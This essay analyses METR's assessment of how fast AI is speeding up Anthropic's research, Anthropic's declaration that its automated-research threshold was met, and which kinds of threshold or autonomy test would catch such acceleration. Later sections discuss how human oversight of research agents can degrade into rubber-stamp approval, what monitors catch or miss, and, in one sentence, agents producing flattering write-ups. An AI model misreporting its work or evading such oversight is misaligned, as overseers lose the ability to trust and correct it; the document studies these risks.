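Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the period up to July 15. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less conviction than before, according to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). By then, the company's models had saturated its best task-based tests, so the rating depended more on how much AI was speeding up research.

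The public version describes that speedup as significant but not yet twofold. METR also read a private version, which Brinsa (2026) compares with the public one in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below a factor of two. It thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

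METR calculated that one leading indicator in the private version implied a speedup of 1.97 times. (A leading indicator changes before the final result does, as a training metric might improve before any finished model gets better.) Nobody can measure AI progress finely enough to distinguish that from a speedup of 2 times. If a normal year brings a ninefold effective scaleup, as in Anthropic's own example, 1.97 times the usual pace gives about a 76-fold scaleup in a year, and twice the pace gives 81-fold.

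METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That seems right, because the threshold is two. Readers of the public version would have concluded that Anthropic had not reached it, when they could have seen from the private version that it might well have.

METR had criticised the previous report, from February, on similar grounds. In May, METR (2026) wrote that the report's evidence was inadequate to support its conclusion about automated research, although METR agreed with the conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR recommended that Anthropic report more evidence that gives early warning. By August Anthropic had such evidence, but the number closest to the threshold was in the non-public version.

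### Eleven weeks of access

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people, or roughly half a person-year of work. METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff. It took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

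The data included training compute, headcount, staff surveys and benchmark scores for models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz quotes METR's list, which adds metrics from different stages of training, Anthropic's analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts for a future model. METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but Brinsa reports that METR got more access than it expected.

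The dates on which each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees were particularly useful, because they let METR put released and unreleased models on one timeline. Outsiders normally see only launch dates. A chart of those dates shows progress late if a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and misses the progress if the company never releases the model.

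METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, while Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers go faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

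The hidden evidence was not decisive either. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about what it showed overall. An outsider who saw all the evidence might therefore reasonably disagree with METR's conclusion.

### An index that rose about twice as fast

The main measurement that METR could publish uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 with how fast they had risen before. It then combined the result with everything else it had seen to reach an overall judgement.

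| Estimate by METR | Pace compared with the earlier rate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Index, main analysis | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8 (95 percent confidence interval) |
| Index, other analysis choices | No single figure | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Index, with all developers' models included | 1.4 times | |
| Overall judgement for October 2026 | About 2 times | 1.3 to 3 would not be surprising |

The overall judgement compares October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Most but not all of the METR team accepted it.

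The confidence interval in the first row understates the true uncertainty. It allows for error in each model's score, but not for the choice of which models to include or for the most important assumption, which is how difficulty is distributed across the tasks. Suppose one model solves 60 of 100 tasks and its successor solves 70. The successor is a small advance if the ten extra tasks are only slightly harder than the rest, but a large one if they are much harder. An index has to assume some distribution of difficulty to put all models on one scale. METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well, so a good fit is little help in choosing between them.

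METR gives two possible explanations for the drop to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was and 1.9 too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case 1.4 would partly reflect other companies' tuning and be a poor guide to Anthropic's own pace.

It is also unclear whether progress became permanently faster or jumped once. In a comment on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026, *dprkay's Shortform*) reads the recent trend in METR's chart as 29 index points a year. Dividing that by METR's ratio of 1.9 gives an earlier trend of about 15. If the trend had stayed at 15 and one unusually large model had added another 14 points, the year's total would still be 29, but the next year would bring only 15.

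Claude Mythos is the obvious candidate for such a jump. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue for a single jump at Mythos with no other change in pace. But the scores of Anthropic's newer internal models kept rising, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9, so a jump alone does not explain the data well. According to dprkay, a jump followed by a smaller change in pace fits the scores well, with a slope 1.63 times the earlier one.

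This alternative matters for the threshold as well as for the size of the number. Anthropic could not have used Mythos to build Mythos, so a jump at that model must have come from earlier work, much of it by people. Only the faster climb afterwards could have come from using Mythos. If dprkay's fit is the better one, the lasting acceleration is less than a doubling, even if AI caused all of it.

METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a gradable result. Anthropic's threshold refers to aggregate capabilities, which are broader. If models are improving more slowly at open-ended work, the aggregate pace is lower than the index suggests. Epoch's and Kirgis's studies of research projects give some reason to suspect this, because the agents did the engineering well but made poor choices about what to pursue.

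The finding did at least surprise people who had studied the question, including METR's own team. Mowshowitz notes that the team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### How much of the speedup came from AI

A faster pace meets Anthropic's definition only if AI is plausibly a substantial cause. A speedup that came simply from Anthropic scaling up its training compute faster would not have counted, and METR confidently ruled out that explanation.

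The other explanations are harder to separate. METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, when the pace first picked up. It guesses that AI accounted for most of the acceleration in October 2026, perhaps 80 percent. METR calls this estimate subjective and substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the matter. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing so much to AI. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted text.

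The remaining public evidence is thin and mixed. In Brinsa's account, one researcher said that coding a single idea used to take a day or two, so people skipped some experiments, and that with AI they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor behind the speedup. In informal Slack polls, answered with emoji, staff estimated on average that Anthropic's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

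Cotra argues that the twelvefold figure is compatible with a doubling of overall progress. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, and labour and chips matter about equally in finding better methods, she estimates that doubling overall progress takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI's contribution has to keep growing to hold the new pace. After several months at that pace, the gain needed might be about tenfold.

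The agreement with the polls is weaker support than it looks. Cotra works backwards from the doubling, and she says that substantially more or less than tenfold is plausible. Anthropic had earlier estimated that a doubling would take something like a fortyfold gain in productivity. On that estimate, a twelvefold gain would multiply the pace of progress by only about 1.6, if every doubling of productivity multiplies the pace by the same factor. People also tend to overrate how much AI helps them, as METR's 2025 trial found.

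### Was the observed pace enough?

Cotra concluded on November 6 that Anthropic already appeared to have crossed its threshold. She compared the current pace with the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. METR's figure of about two is just enough to meet the threshold on that comparison, provided Anthropic had no faster run of three model generations in the earlier period.

But Anthropic's definition has a second baseline, the pace it would expect today without significant help from AI. METR's central figures fall short of a doubling against this baseline. With the earlier pace set at 1, the pace in October was 2. If AI caused 80 percent of the increase, new staff and other changes would have brought Anthropic to 1.2 without it. Doubling that would require a pace of 2.4, which is more than the actual pace of 2.

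Put another way, AI had multiplied the pace by 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) get the same figure from METR's estimates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a forecast from the AI Futures Project. Even that was far above what they had expected. Less than three months earlier, under their most aggressive model, the chance of a speedup that large by November was below 4 percent.

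The evidence is too imprecise to show whether Anthropic crossed the threshold in October. If the true pace was 3, at the top of the range METR considered unsurprising, and AI caused the same share of the increase, Anthropic would have reached 1.4 without AI and so would have met the threshold on both baselines.

METR reviewed the August Risk Report separately and agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed what METR calls an early warning threshold. These judgements are consistent because a company can pass a warning level well before its research becomes dangerous. The evidence for a crossing was the indicator's value of 1.97 and Anthropic's private admission that the true figure might be above two.

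There were good reasons to doubt that Anthropic had reached a doubling by July 15. The 1.97 came from a single indicator, and Anthropic thought its overall estimate was more likely too high than too low. If AI's contribution was growing quickly over the summer, it was smaller in July than in October. Lifland and colleagues ran one version of their model with AI speeding up progress 1.2 times in May and 1.7 times in November. A steady climb between those points would put mid-July at between 1.3 and 1.4. The May figure is only an assumption, but Anthropic would have needed an unusually early jump to reach 2 by July 15.

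METR published its review almost four months after that date. At twice its old pace, Anthropic would by then have made as much progress as it used to make in more than seven months. The index also lags behind the research, so the research in October may have been moving faster than the scores showed.

### From "may imminently meet" to met

Anthropic filed the prospectus for its share sale on October 26. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads it as describing a business plan centered on recursive self-improvement, which the company calls "closing the loop". By his account, Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this.

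The first amendment followed on November 2. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that it added third-quarter results and new text on AI safety. Anthropic now told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, as quoted by Cotra. METR's two publications came out three days later. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its Responsible Scaling Policy, responded that he shared many of METR's conclusions but found it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them as commercially necessary.

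On November 9, Anthropic reported with some uncertainty, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, that the model did not meet the threshold. Anthropic declared the threshold met in the next day's amendment, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress.

The definition allows this because it applies when Anthropic observes *or expects* a doubling. A hypothetical case shows how both statements can be correct. Suppose a company's research is moving at 1.8 times the pace it would have without AI. Its newest model has gone through all the usual tests and cannot replace the research staff. The company is training a stronger model that it expects to raise the pace to 2.3 times by spring. In the newest model's system card, the company should report that the model does not meet the threshold. But the company itself has already met it, because it expects AI to more than double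 its pace of research.

The finding about Mythos 5.2 also followed a similar one about its predecessor, Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had judged that Mythos 5.1 remained well below the capability of the company's human researchers and engineers, and had rated the risk from automated research as low. That judgement mostly concerns whether a model can substitute for those staff, so Anthropic could reach it repeatedly even while the pace of progress rose steadily.

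The same clause explains how a company can go from "may imminently meet" to "met" in eight days. That is too short a time to measure a change in the pace of AI progress, but long enough to revise a forecast. Anthropic may have had a promising result from a model in training, or it may have reconsidered evidence it had held for months. METR's report may also have influenced the company, though Anthropic had already seen the evidence that METR used.

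Outsiders cannot tell which of these happened, because Anthropic has not disclosed what pace it expects, by when, or how confident it is. METR, an outside organization, saw forecasts of a future model's metrics during its eleven weeks of work, but it finished on October 29 and published before the declaration. Its conclusions are consistent with Anthropic's forecast but do not verify it, because they concern the pace in October.

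The definition requires that still greater acceleration seem likely, and METR's view of the next year does support that forecast. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent such acceleration, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers have to take this finding on trust as well. METR acknowledged that readers were relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

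Anthropic's choice of document gives reason both to trust the declaration and to suspect it. Under US securities law, a company that leaves a material fact out of a prospectus can be liable to the people who buy its shares, so Anthropic had a strong reason to disclose a crossing that it believed in. But it was also selling a business plan built on AI that improves AI, and a statement that this was starting to work would be welcome to investors who believed in the plan. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed a week later on November 17, offers about 801 million new shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, which would raise about $59 billion at the middle of that range.

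The declaration looks more like an honest judgment of a close case than an attempt to impress investors. It gave Anthropic additional obligations under its own policy. METR, which Anthropic did not pay, had reached a similar view of the pace and most of its cause, and Anthropic had told METR privately in August that it might already have crossed the threshold. If Anthropic had only wanted to impress investors, it could have quoted the twelvefold figure from its staff.

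### What people were still doing

Anthropic declared its threshold met while people were still running its research. According to Brinsa, METR mainly described AI helping people, with early signs of more autonomous work in some parts of model training. Anthropic estimated that Claude led about a quarter of the company's research and development in August, and people were involved in all of the measured work.

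The researcher who talked about skipped experiments best illustrates how this could raise the pace. If she had ten ideas in a month and each took two days to implement, coding them all would take twenty days, nearly all her working time, so she would pick the three or four that looked best and drop the rest. If Claude can implement each one in an hour or two, she can try all ten. She still has to come up with the ideas or choose among Claude's suggestions, wait for chips, and decide which of the ten small results deserves a large training run.

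Some of the ideas she used to drop will turn out to be good, but most will not, so her output rises by much less than the number of experiments. It can still rise a good deal without any change in who makes the decisions.

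## Do these thresholds catch faster research that people still direct?

Only some capability thresholds catch the faster, human-directed research that autonomy tests miss. Anthropic declared its threshold met while people were still directing its research, so that research would not have triggered an autonomy test. A substitution threshold misses nearly everything that an autonomy test misses. An uplift threshold is met early in human-directed acceleration. An outcome threshold catches this acceleration only if the speedup it requires is small enough to reach while people still do part of the work.

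### Five cases

Two of these invented cases are the laboratories from the earlier example.

- People direct the research, AI does most of the work, and progress doubles (laboratory B).
- Progress would have halved without AI, because good ideas have become harder to find. AI doubles it, which only restores the old pace.
- A new model could double the pace of research under human direction, but its developer keeps it from researchers while investigating a safety problem.
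- AI runs the whole research cycle without people and makes slow progress (laboratory A).
- An outside laboratory buys access to a developer's model and doubles the pace of its own research, which people still direct.

| Case | Substitution threshold | Uplift threshold | Outcome threshold | Autonomy test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People direct AI and progress doubles | No, unless it covers only junior staff | Yes | Yes, if the stated speedup is twofold or less | No |
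| AI offsets a slowdown | No | Yes | No | No |
| A capable model stays unused | Only if it could replace the staff | Yes, if the test is what it could do | Only on a forecast that researchers will use it | No |
| A closed loop makes slow progress | No | No | No | Yes |
| An outside laboratory speeds up | No | Probably | Depends on whose progress counts | No |

In the first case, people still do something that the models cannot, so the models do not cross a threshold that requires a model to replace the whole research staff, however fast the research goes. They might have crossed Anthropic's old entry-level threshold, but the company dropped it in February.

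The second case is plausible. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) notes that computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have all needed far more research labour over time just to keep progress steady. Anthropic has excluded this case since July, and Google DeepMind excludes it too, because its acceleration level requires progress faster than historical rates. But for misalignment risk, this case is as serious as the first, since AI may be doing just as much of the research. The company would also find it hard to withdraw a model that turned out to be unsafe, because its progress would halve.

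An unused model matters mainly because someone might steal it. Thieves who had their own researchers would not need the model to replace a research staff, so a threshold based on substitution could leave a very useful model with weaker security.

The frameworks mostly leave open whether a threshold is met when the model speeds up research at an outside laboratory. Google DeepMind does not specify who must have used the model, and Anthropic does not specify whose progress counts. A developer can see how much its customers use a model, but not how fast their research is going. A customer's own policy may not catch the faster research either, since Meta's and xAI's policies have no AI research threshold.

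It is also unclear whether the buyer's speedup should count if the buyer is behind the leading laboratory. A laboratory that is a year behind the leader and moves twice as fast would catch up in a year. Until then, it would be rediscovering things the leader already knew, so the world's most capable model would arrive no sooner. After that, it would be the leader, and its speed would determine how soon more capable models arrived.

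An uplift threshold does best in this comparison, because a model that doubles an outside laboratory's pace would probably help its developer's own researchers about as much. But the threshold would also be triggered at a company where AI helps everyone while a chip shortage keeps progress at its old pace.

### How much speed fits under a doubling rule

A large speedup can fall below an outcome threshold set at double the normal overall pace of progress. In Anthropic's example, where compute and algorithms contribute equally, doubling the pace of algorithmic progress alone gives only 1.5 times the normal overall pace. A company could sustain that pace for four years, making six years of normal progress, without meeting the threshold.

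The requirement depends on how much of normal progress comes from better algorithms. Call that share *w*, measured on a logarithmic scale so that repeated multiplication becomes addition. If algorithmic progress speeds up by a factor *m* and compute grows as usual, then:

overall speedup = (1 − *w*) + *w* × *m*

For a doubling, *m* has to be 1 + 1/*w*. When *w* is one half, as in Anthropic's example, that is three.

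Nobody knows *w* precisely. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) collect estimates of algorithmic progress that range from 2.5-fold a year, for the initial training of frontier-scale models, to 10-fold, for the whole process of building a model. They also cite four- to fivefold annual growth in training compute. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, the 2.5-fold estimate implies that *w* is about 0.38 and that algorithmic progress would have to be 3.6 times as fast to double the overall pace. The 10-fold estimate implies that *w* is about 0.6 and that algorithmic progress would have to be only 2.7 times as fast.

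### How small the human share has to be

People keep some steps of the research for as long as they direct it, and those steps limit how fast the whole can go. Suppose AI speeds up a share *f* of the work by a factor *s*, and people do the rest at their old pace. If the steps follow one another, then:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

This is Amdahl's law, a result from computer science about programs that can run only partly in parallel. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies it to work with AI, treating the novel part of a task as the part that cannot run in parallel.

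If AI does 80 percent of the research work 20 times as fast as people, the research as a whole goes about 4.2 times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, the speedup would be only fivefold, because people would still need a fifth of the original time. Raising AI's share to 90 percent at the same speed gives a speedup of 6.9. At this stage, a model that can take on new kinds of work speeds up research more than one that does the same work faster. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes this distinction in an economic model, in which better technology both gets more research out of each chip and shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do.

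Companies are already running into this limit. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's report that Claude sessions spend around 80 percent of their time waiting for human input. Removing every wait would make an average session five times as fast. Research would speed up less, because one person often runs several sessions and can attend to only one at a time. Pistillo and colleagues argue that each further step a company hands to AI brings a bigger speedup than the last, so companies give up more and more speed by keeping people involved.

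To connect faster work to faster progress, we also need to know how much labour matters compared with chips. A simple production function is:

pace of algorithmic progress = (effective labour)^*a* × (compute for experiments)^(1 − *a*)

Each quantity is a multiple of what it would be without AI. Effective labour is the amount of research work that people and AI do together, so the bottleneck formula gives its value. The exponent *a* measures how much labour matters to the pace of research. If compute for experiments stays on its usual path, its multiple is 1 and the pace is effective labour raised to the power *a*.

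With an exponent of 0.5, tripling algorithmic progress takes nine times the effective labour, because the square root of nine is three. With 0.8, it takes about four times. The table shows how much of the original work people could still do at their old pace if algorithmic progress tripled.

| Labour exponent | Effective labour needed | Largest unaided human share if AI's part takes no time | Largest unaided human share if AI is 20 times as fast |
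|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 39 times | 2.6% | Out of reach |
| 0.5 | 9 times | 11% | 6% |
| 0.8 | 3.9 times | 25% | 21% |
| 1.0 | 3 times | 33% | 30% |

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, assume a median exponent of 0.5. For extra researchers working in parallel, they multiply this by 0.6 because the researchers duplicate some of each other's work, which gives the 0.3 in the first row. The exponent therefore depends on whether AI makes each researcher faster or adds more of them.

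Different values of the exponent also explain much of the earlier disagreement about how much more productive researchers must be to double overall progress. If all three estimates assume that algorithms supply half of normal progress, Redwood Research's fivefold figure corresponds to an exponent of about 0.68, the AI Futures Project's eightfold figure to about 0.53, and Anthropic's fortyfold figure to about 0.3.

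A human share of 11 percent could fill a researcher's whole week. Suppose a project used to take her nine weeks, including one week of choosing experiments, judging results and approving runs. If AI now does the other eight weeks' work almost instantly, she finishes a project every week and spends all her time on those decisions. An autonomy test would show a person making every important choice, even though she completes nine times as much research as before.

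Anthropic's own figures suggest that doubling overall progress would require a large speedup from AI. In the company's summer measurements, AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent of research and development. If people did the other 10 percent at their old pace, AI would have to make the 90 percent about six times as fast to double overall progress with an exponent of 0.8, and 81 times as fast with an exponent of 0.5.

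These calculations assume that training compute and compute for experiments both keep growing at their usual rates, that labour and compute can partly replace each other, and that finding ideas gets no harder than usual. They also assume that human and AI steps happen one after the other. If people can review one project while agents work on the next, people can keep a larger share of the work. *The Novelty Bottleneck* mentions a related objection, known as Gustafson's law, that a faster machine lets people attempt bigger problems instead of finishing the same one sooner. For example, a researcher might run ten experiments where she used to run three.

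### What economists expect before full automation

Much of the economic literature starts from full automation. Davidson and Houlden imagine AI that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. By their formula, the larger workforce speeds up software progress 2.8-fold and the faster thinking 5.5-fold, or about 15-fold together. They also cite surveys of AI researchers that imply a speedup of between 10-fold and 28-fold. They settled on a median estimate of 8-fold and a range from 2-fold to 32-fold, partly because weaker AI systems might already have found the easier improvements. They therefore expect some of the acceleration to come before full automation.

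Their median estimate, an eightfold speedup, is for software alone. If software supplies half of normal progress, as they assume, and compute keeps growing as usual, overall progress would be 4.5 times as fast. A company could therefore replace its whole research staff with AI and still fall short, at first, of the fivefold pace in OpenAI's lagging indicator for Critical. About 15 percent of their distribution lies below the threefold software speedup needed to double the overall pace. In those cases, the company would cross a substitution threshold but not an outcome threshold.

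Davidson and Houlden also assume that labour can make up for a shortage of chips to a fair degree. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tested this assumption with two models in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* and got opposite results. In their baseline model, labour and compute are strong substitutes, so plentiful AI labour could keep speeding up research. In their second model, experiments have to grow along with frontier training runs, and extra labour achieves almost nothing without extra chips. Both results are tentative because they had limited data on wages and research compute.

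Even a milder version of the second model would change what a doubling rule can catch. Suppose labour and compute matter equally at the start but are hard to substitute for each other, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. The elasticity measures how easily more of one can make up for less of the other, and it is 1 in the production function above. The pace of algorithmic progress is then 2*L*/(*L* + 1), where *L* is effective labour. Nine times the labour gives a pace of 1.8, and no amount of labour gives more than 2. With training compute on its usual path, overall progress could never exceed 1.5 times its normal pace, so neither people with AI nor AI alone could double it.

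METR's central figures for October imply that AI had multiplied Anthropic's overall pace by about 1.7. That would be impossible in this example, which suggests that Anthropic's limit is less tight. But METR's estimate is very uncertain, and Anthropic may have had more chips for experiments than its earlier growth suggests.

Anthropic's definition also requires that even greater acceleration seem likely, and this is difficult to meet if people keep doing a fixed share of the work. If they always do 10 percent of it unaided, effective labour can never rise more than tenfold. With an exponent of 0.5, overall progress would level off at about 2.1 times its normal pace, however good the models became at the other 90 percent. To meet the definition, the company would have to expect the human share to shrink or further acceleration to come from another source.

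Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of model training much more than others, which could produce temporary "growth spurts". For example, if the low-level code that runs on chips is at 50 percent of its maximum efficiency, AI can at most double it. After that, progress depends on other parts of training, which AI may not speed up.

In Cunningham and colleagues' model, acceleration sustains itself without more people or chips if each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimate the actual gain at about 9 percent a point, because Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain over roughly the period between the two models. At 15 percent a point, the gain would have compounded to more than ninefold. They call this calculation very rough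 and think the gain per point is probably rising.

Their condition holds human labour constant, but not necessarily at zero. Acceleration could therefore sustain itself for a while with people in charge, if each new model made those people sufficiently more productive. Full automation would not guarantee self-sustaining acceleration, because the difficulty of finding new ideas might grow faster than AI labour.

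Overcoming that difficulty depends on the returns to research effort, which measure how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If the returns are above 1, progress accelerates after full automation. Chan and colleagues report central estimates by Epoch AI researchers of between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI research, though in two of the fields the uncertainty range extends below 1. If the returns stayed at that level and nothing else slowed research, full automation would make progress ten times as fast within about a year and a half. A company that waited until full automation to raise the alarm might have little time to respond.

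Davidson and Houlden cite two sceptics, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who doubt that such an explosion would improve algorithms more than tenfold. Algorithms usually improve threefold in a year, so at triple speed a tenfold improvement would take about eight months. Even a burst that short could meet a doubling rule, particularly since Anthropic's definition sets no minimum duration for the faster pace.

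Forecasters were also cautious. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) asked experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) about a more than threefold rise in the pace of progress. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the experts gave a median 20 percent chance of a tripling by 2029, and the superforecasters gave 8 percent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the forecasters' figure rose to 18 percent if AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. They made these forecasts in August 2025, before METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. In the production function above, a tripling would take 25 times the effective labour with an exponent of 0.5, leaving people at most 4 percent of the original work. With an exponent of 0.8, they could keep 13 percent.

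### Which thresholds catch it?

Substitution thresholds mostly fail to catch faster research that people still direct. METR made essentially this objection to Anthropic's February report. Events in November supported the objection, because Anthropic would not have made its declaration if its definition had contained only the substitution path. Google DeepMind's automation level and Amazon's threshold have the same weakness.

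Uplift thresholds catch this kind of acceleration early, perhaps while its effect is still small. OpenAI's High level describes an assistant for every researcher. If each assistant were as productive as the researcher, effective labour would at most roughly double. On the same assumptions as before, that would raise overall progress by about 20 percent with an exponent of 0.5, or 37 percent with 0.8. Thomas Kwa argues in a July post in METR's *Notes* that the eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic implies that coding agents alone had more than doubled individual researchers' productivity. If he is right, an uplift threshold set at a doubling would have been crossed at least four months before Anthropic's declaration.

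In practice, the High rating may come later, because OpenAI tests for it with models working alone. By November, when OpenAI first rated a model High, agents were doing 5.7 workdays for each human workday, according to Pistillo and colleagues.

Outcome thresholds catch human-directed acceleration if they distinguish AI's contribution from human advances and require a low enough speedup. Reasoning models, one such human advance, improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models, according to Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* Anthropic's threshold of a doubling leaves room for people to do between 11 and 25 percent of the original work unaided, for exponents from 0.5 to 0.8, if AI does its part instantly. Google DeepMind's acceleration level would leave about the same room if "substantially" means a doubling.

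OpenAI's fivefold indicator leaves much less of the work to people. If compute keeps growing as usual, algorithmic progress would have to be nine times as fast, which takes about 16 times the effective labour with an exponent of 0.8 and 81 times with an exponent of 0.5. Out of every 40 hours that research used to take, people could still do about two and a half hours in the first case and half an hour in the second. The indicator's wording allows people to keep directing the research, but a company would probably have to automate nearly everything else to reach that pace.

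## Would a test of autonomy work better?

An autonomy test gives poor warning of fast research, because the pace of progress can double while people still make the decisions. It is better suited to showing whether people still control how a company builds its models, which an outcome threshold does not measure. A policy meant to guard against both fast research and the loss of human control would therefore need both kinds of test.

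### The case for asking who decides

AI research depends on a fairly small number of important decisions, such as which questions to pursue, which experiments get a large share of the chips, whether a result is real, and whether a new method goes into the next flagship model. An inspector can ask who makes each decision and compare the answers with approval records and computer permissions. If a company says no AI agent can start a run on more than 1,000 chips without a person's consent, the inspector can test this by having an agent try to start one.

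Pace is much harder to check than autonomy, which can be tested without estimating progress. METR spent about half a person-year on Anthropic's records and interviews, and still would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. Anthropic's definition also requires an estimate of how fast the company would be moving without AI. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who worked on the study of whole research projects by Kirgis and colleagues, notes that anyone can see researchers are producing more, but true progress becomes clear only in retrospect.

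A test of autonomy can also give a warning before research speeds up. Where people always do a fixed share of the work, that share limits the pace of research. Laboratory A, where AI runs the whole cycle at half the old pace, no longer has this limit, so its pace could jump within weeks if it replaced its models with much better ones.

Narayanan thinks the ceiling is worth keeping. He expects companies to hand AI any work they understand well enough to specify as a task, leaving people with the work between tasks, which is hard to formalise. People would remain a bottleneck, which he considers essential for staying in control. They would not have to follow every task if the process had enough points of oversight and companies invested in human understanding. A fully closed loop could upset this balance, so he argues that regulating it is more important and more practical than regulating compute,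 superintelligence or harm.

Developers would also find an autonomy rule easier to obey. A company can comply by keeping people in charge of a list of decisions, but it can't be sure of staying below a twofold speedup, because it may not learn how fast its research was moving until months later. That difference matters a great deal if breaking the rule is a crime.

### What an approval can hide

Suppose agents run a company's whole research cycle, and once a week an employee receives a list of 200 proposed experiments. She approves them all in an hour, at 18 seconds each. Because a person approves every experiment, the research is not fully autonomous on a literal reading, but the company would run the same experiments without her. The company could keep her in place just to stay below the threshold. It could also reach this point by accident, if its agents proposed more experiments every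 month and she had no more time to read them.

Companies have published more about how much work agents do than about how closely people review it, but the amount of work limits how close the review can be. In August, agents at Anthropic worked six hours for every hour employees worked. An employee who spent two hours of an eight-hour day on review would have had two and a half minutes for each hour of agent work. On the same assumption, a researcher at OpenAI would have had just under five minutes in August and a little over two and a half in November. These figures probably make review look worse than it is, since agents spend some of their time waiting for experiments to finish and a short summary may be enough for routine work.

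Summaries help only if they are accurate. Anyone who relied on the flattering write-ups in Epoch AI's October study to approve the next experiment would have based that decision on false information.

Other evidence suggests that people were still doing more than approving the agents' work. Agents at OpenAI often needed human intervention within half a day's work, and Claude sessions at Anthropic spent most of their time waiting for human input. Agents that stop so often cannot yet run the research alone, though the people who restart them may not understand everything the agents have done. Supervision is also looser in some places than in others. Chan and colleagues say the 26 percent of research and development that Claude led in August had "only high-level supervision".

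One of the three measures Anthropic proposed in September directly concerns its ability to oversee what agents do on its systems and to intervene. This is more useful than counting approvals because it also covers whether people can step in. But being able to stop an agent helps only if somebody notices that it needs to be stopped. Software that checks for forbidden commands may catch an agent copying model weights but miss a month of permitted experiments built on a mistaken result. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators from several organisations work inside the company and monitor these measures, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

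Inspectors could also test the reviewers by slipping ten flawed proposals into the weekly list and counting how many each reviewer rejects. A reviewer who normally catches 30 percent of such flaws would miss all ten only about 3 percent of the time, so a test this small would usually expose a reviewer who approves everything. The test would be much worse at distinguishing a good reviewer from a mediocre one, and it could cover only the kinds of flaw that inspectors know how to plant.

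An autonomy test also has to specify what must be autonomous. Engineers have long used software that tries out training settings unattended overnight and keeps the best ones. A test applied to single tasks would flag this harmless practice. But if the test applied to the whole process, it might never flag a company whose executives still chose its goals. The scale behind Anthropic's 26 percent figure has the same ambiguity. Narayanan reads its top level, at which AI works without human involvement, as full autonomy on a task, which is well short of AI building its own successor.

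An autonomy test would not have detected Anthropic's crossing of the capability threshold in November, even with better reviewers and clearer definitions, because people really were directing the research.

### What would a ban on self-improvement cover?

Lawmakers who want to stop AI from improving itself have not settled on either kind of test. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the most prominent bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September 2026. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, presents the bill as a way to stop companies from building machines that humans cannot control, but the bill's text is mostly about what AI systems can do.

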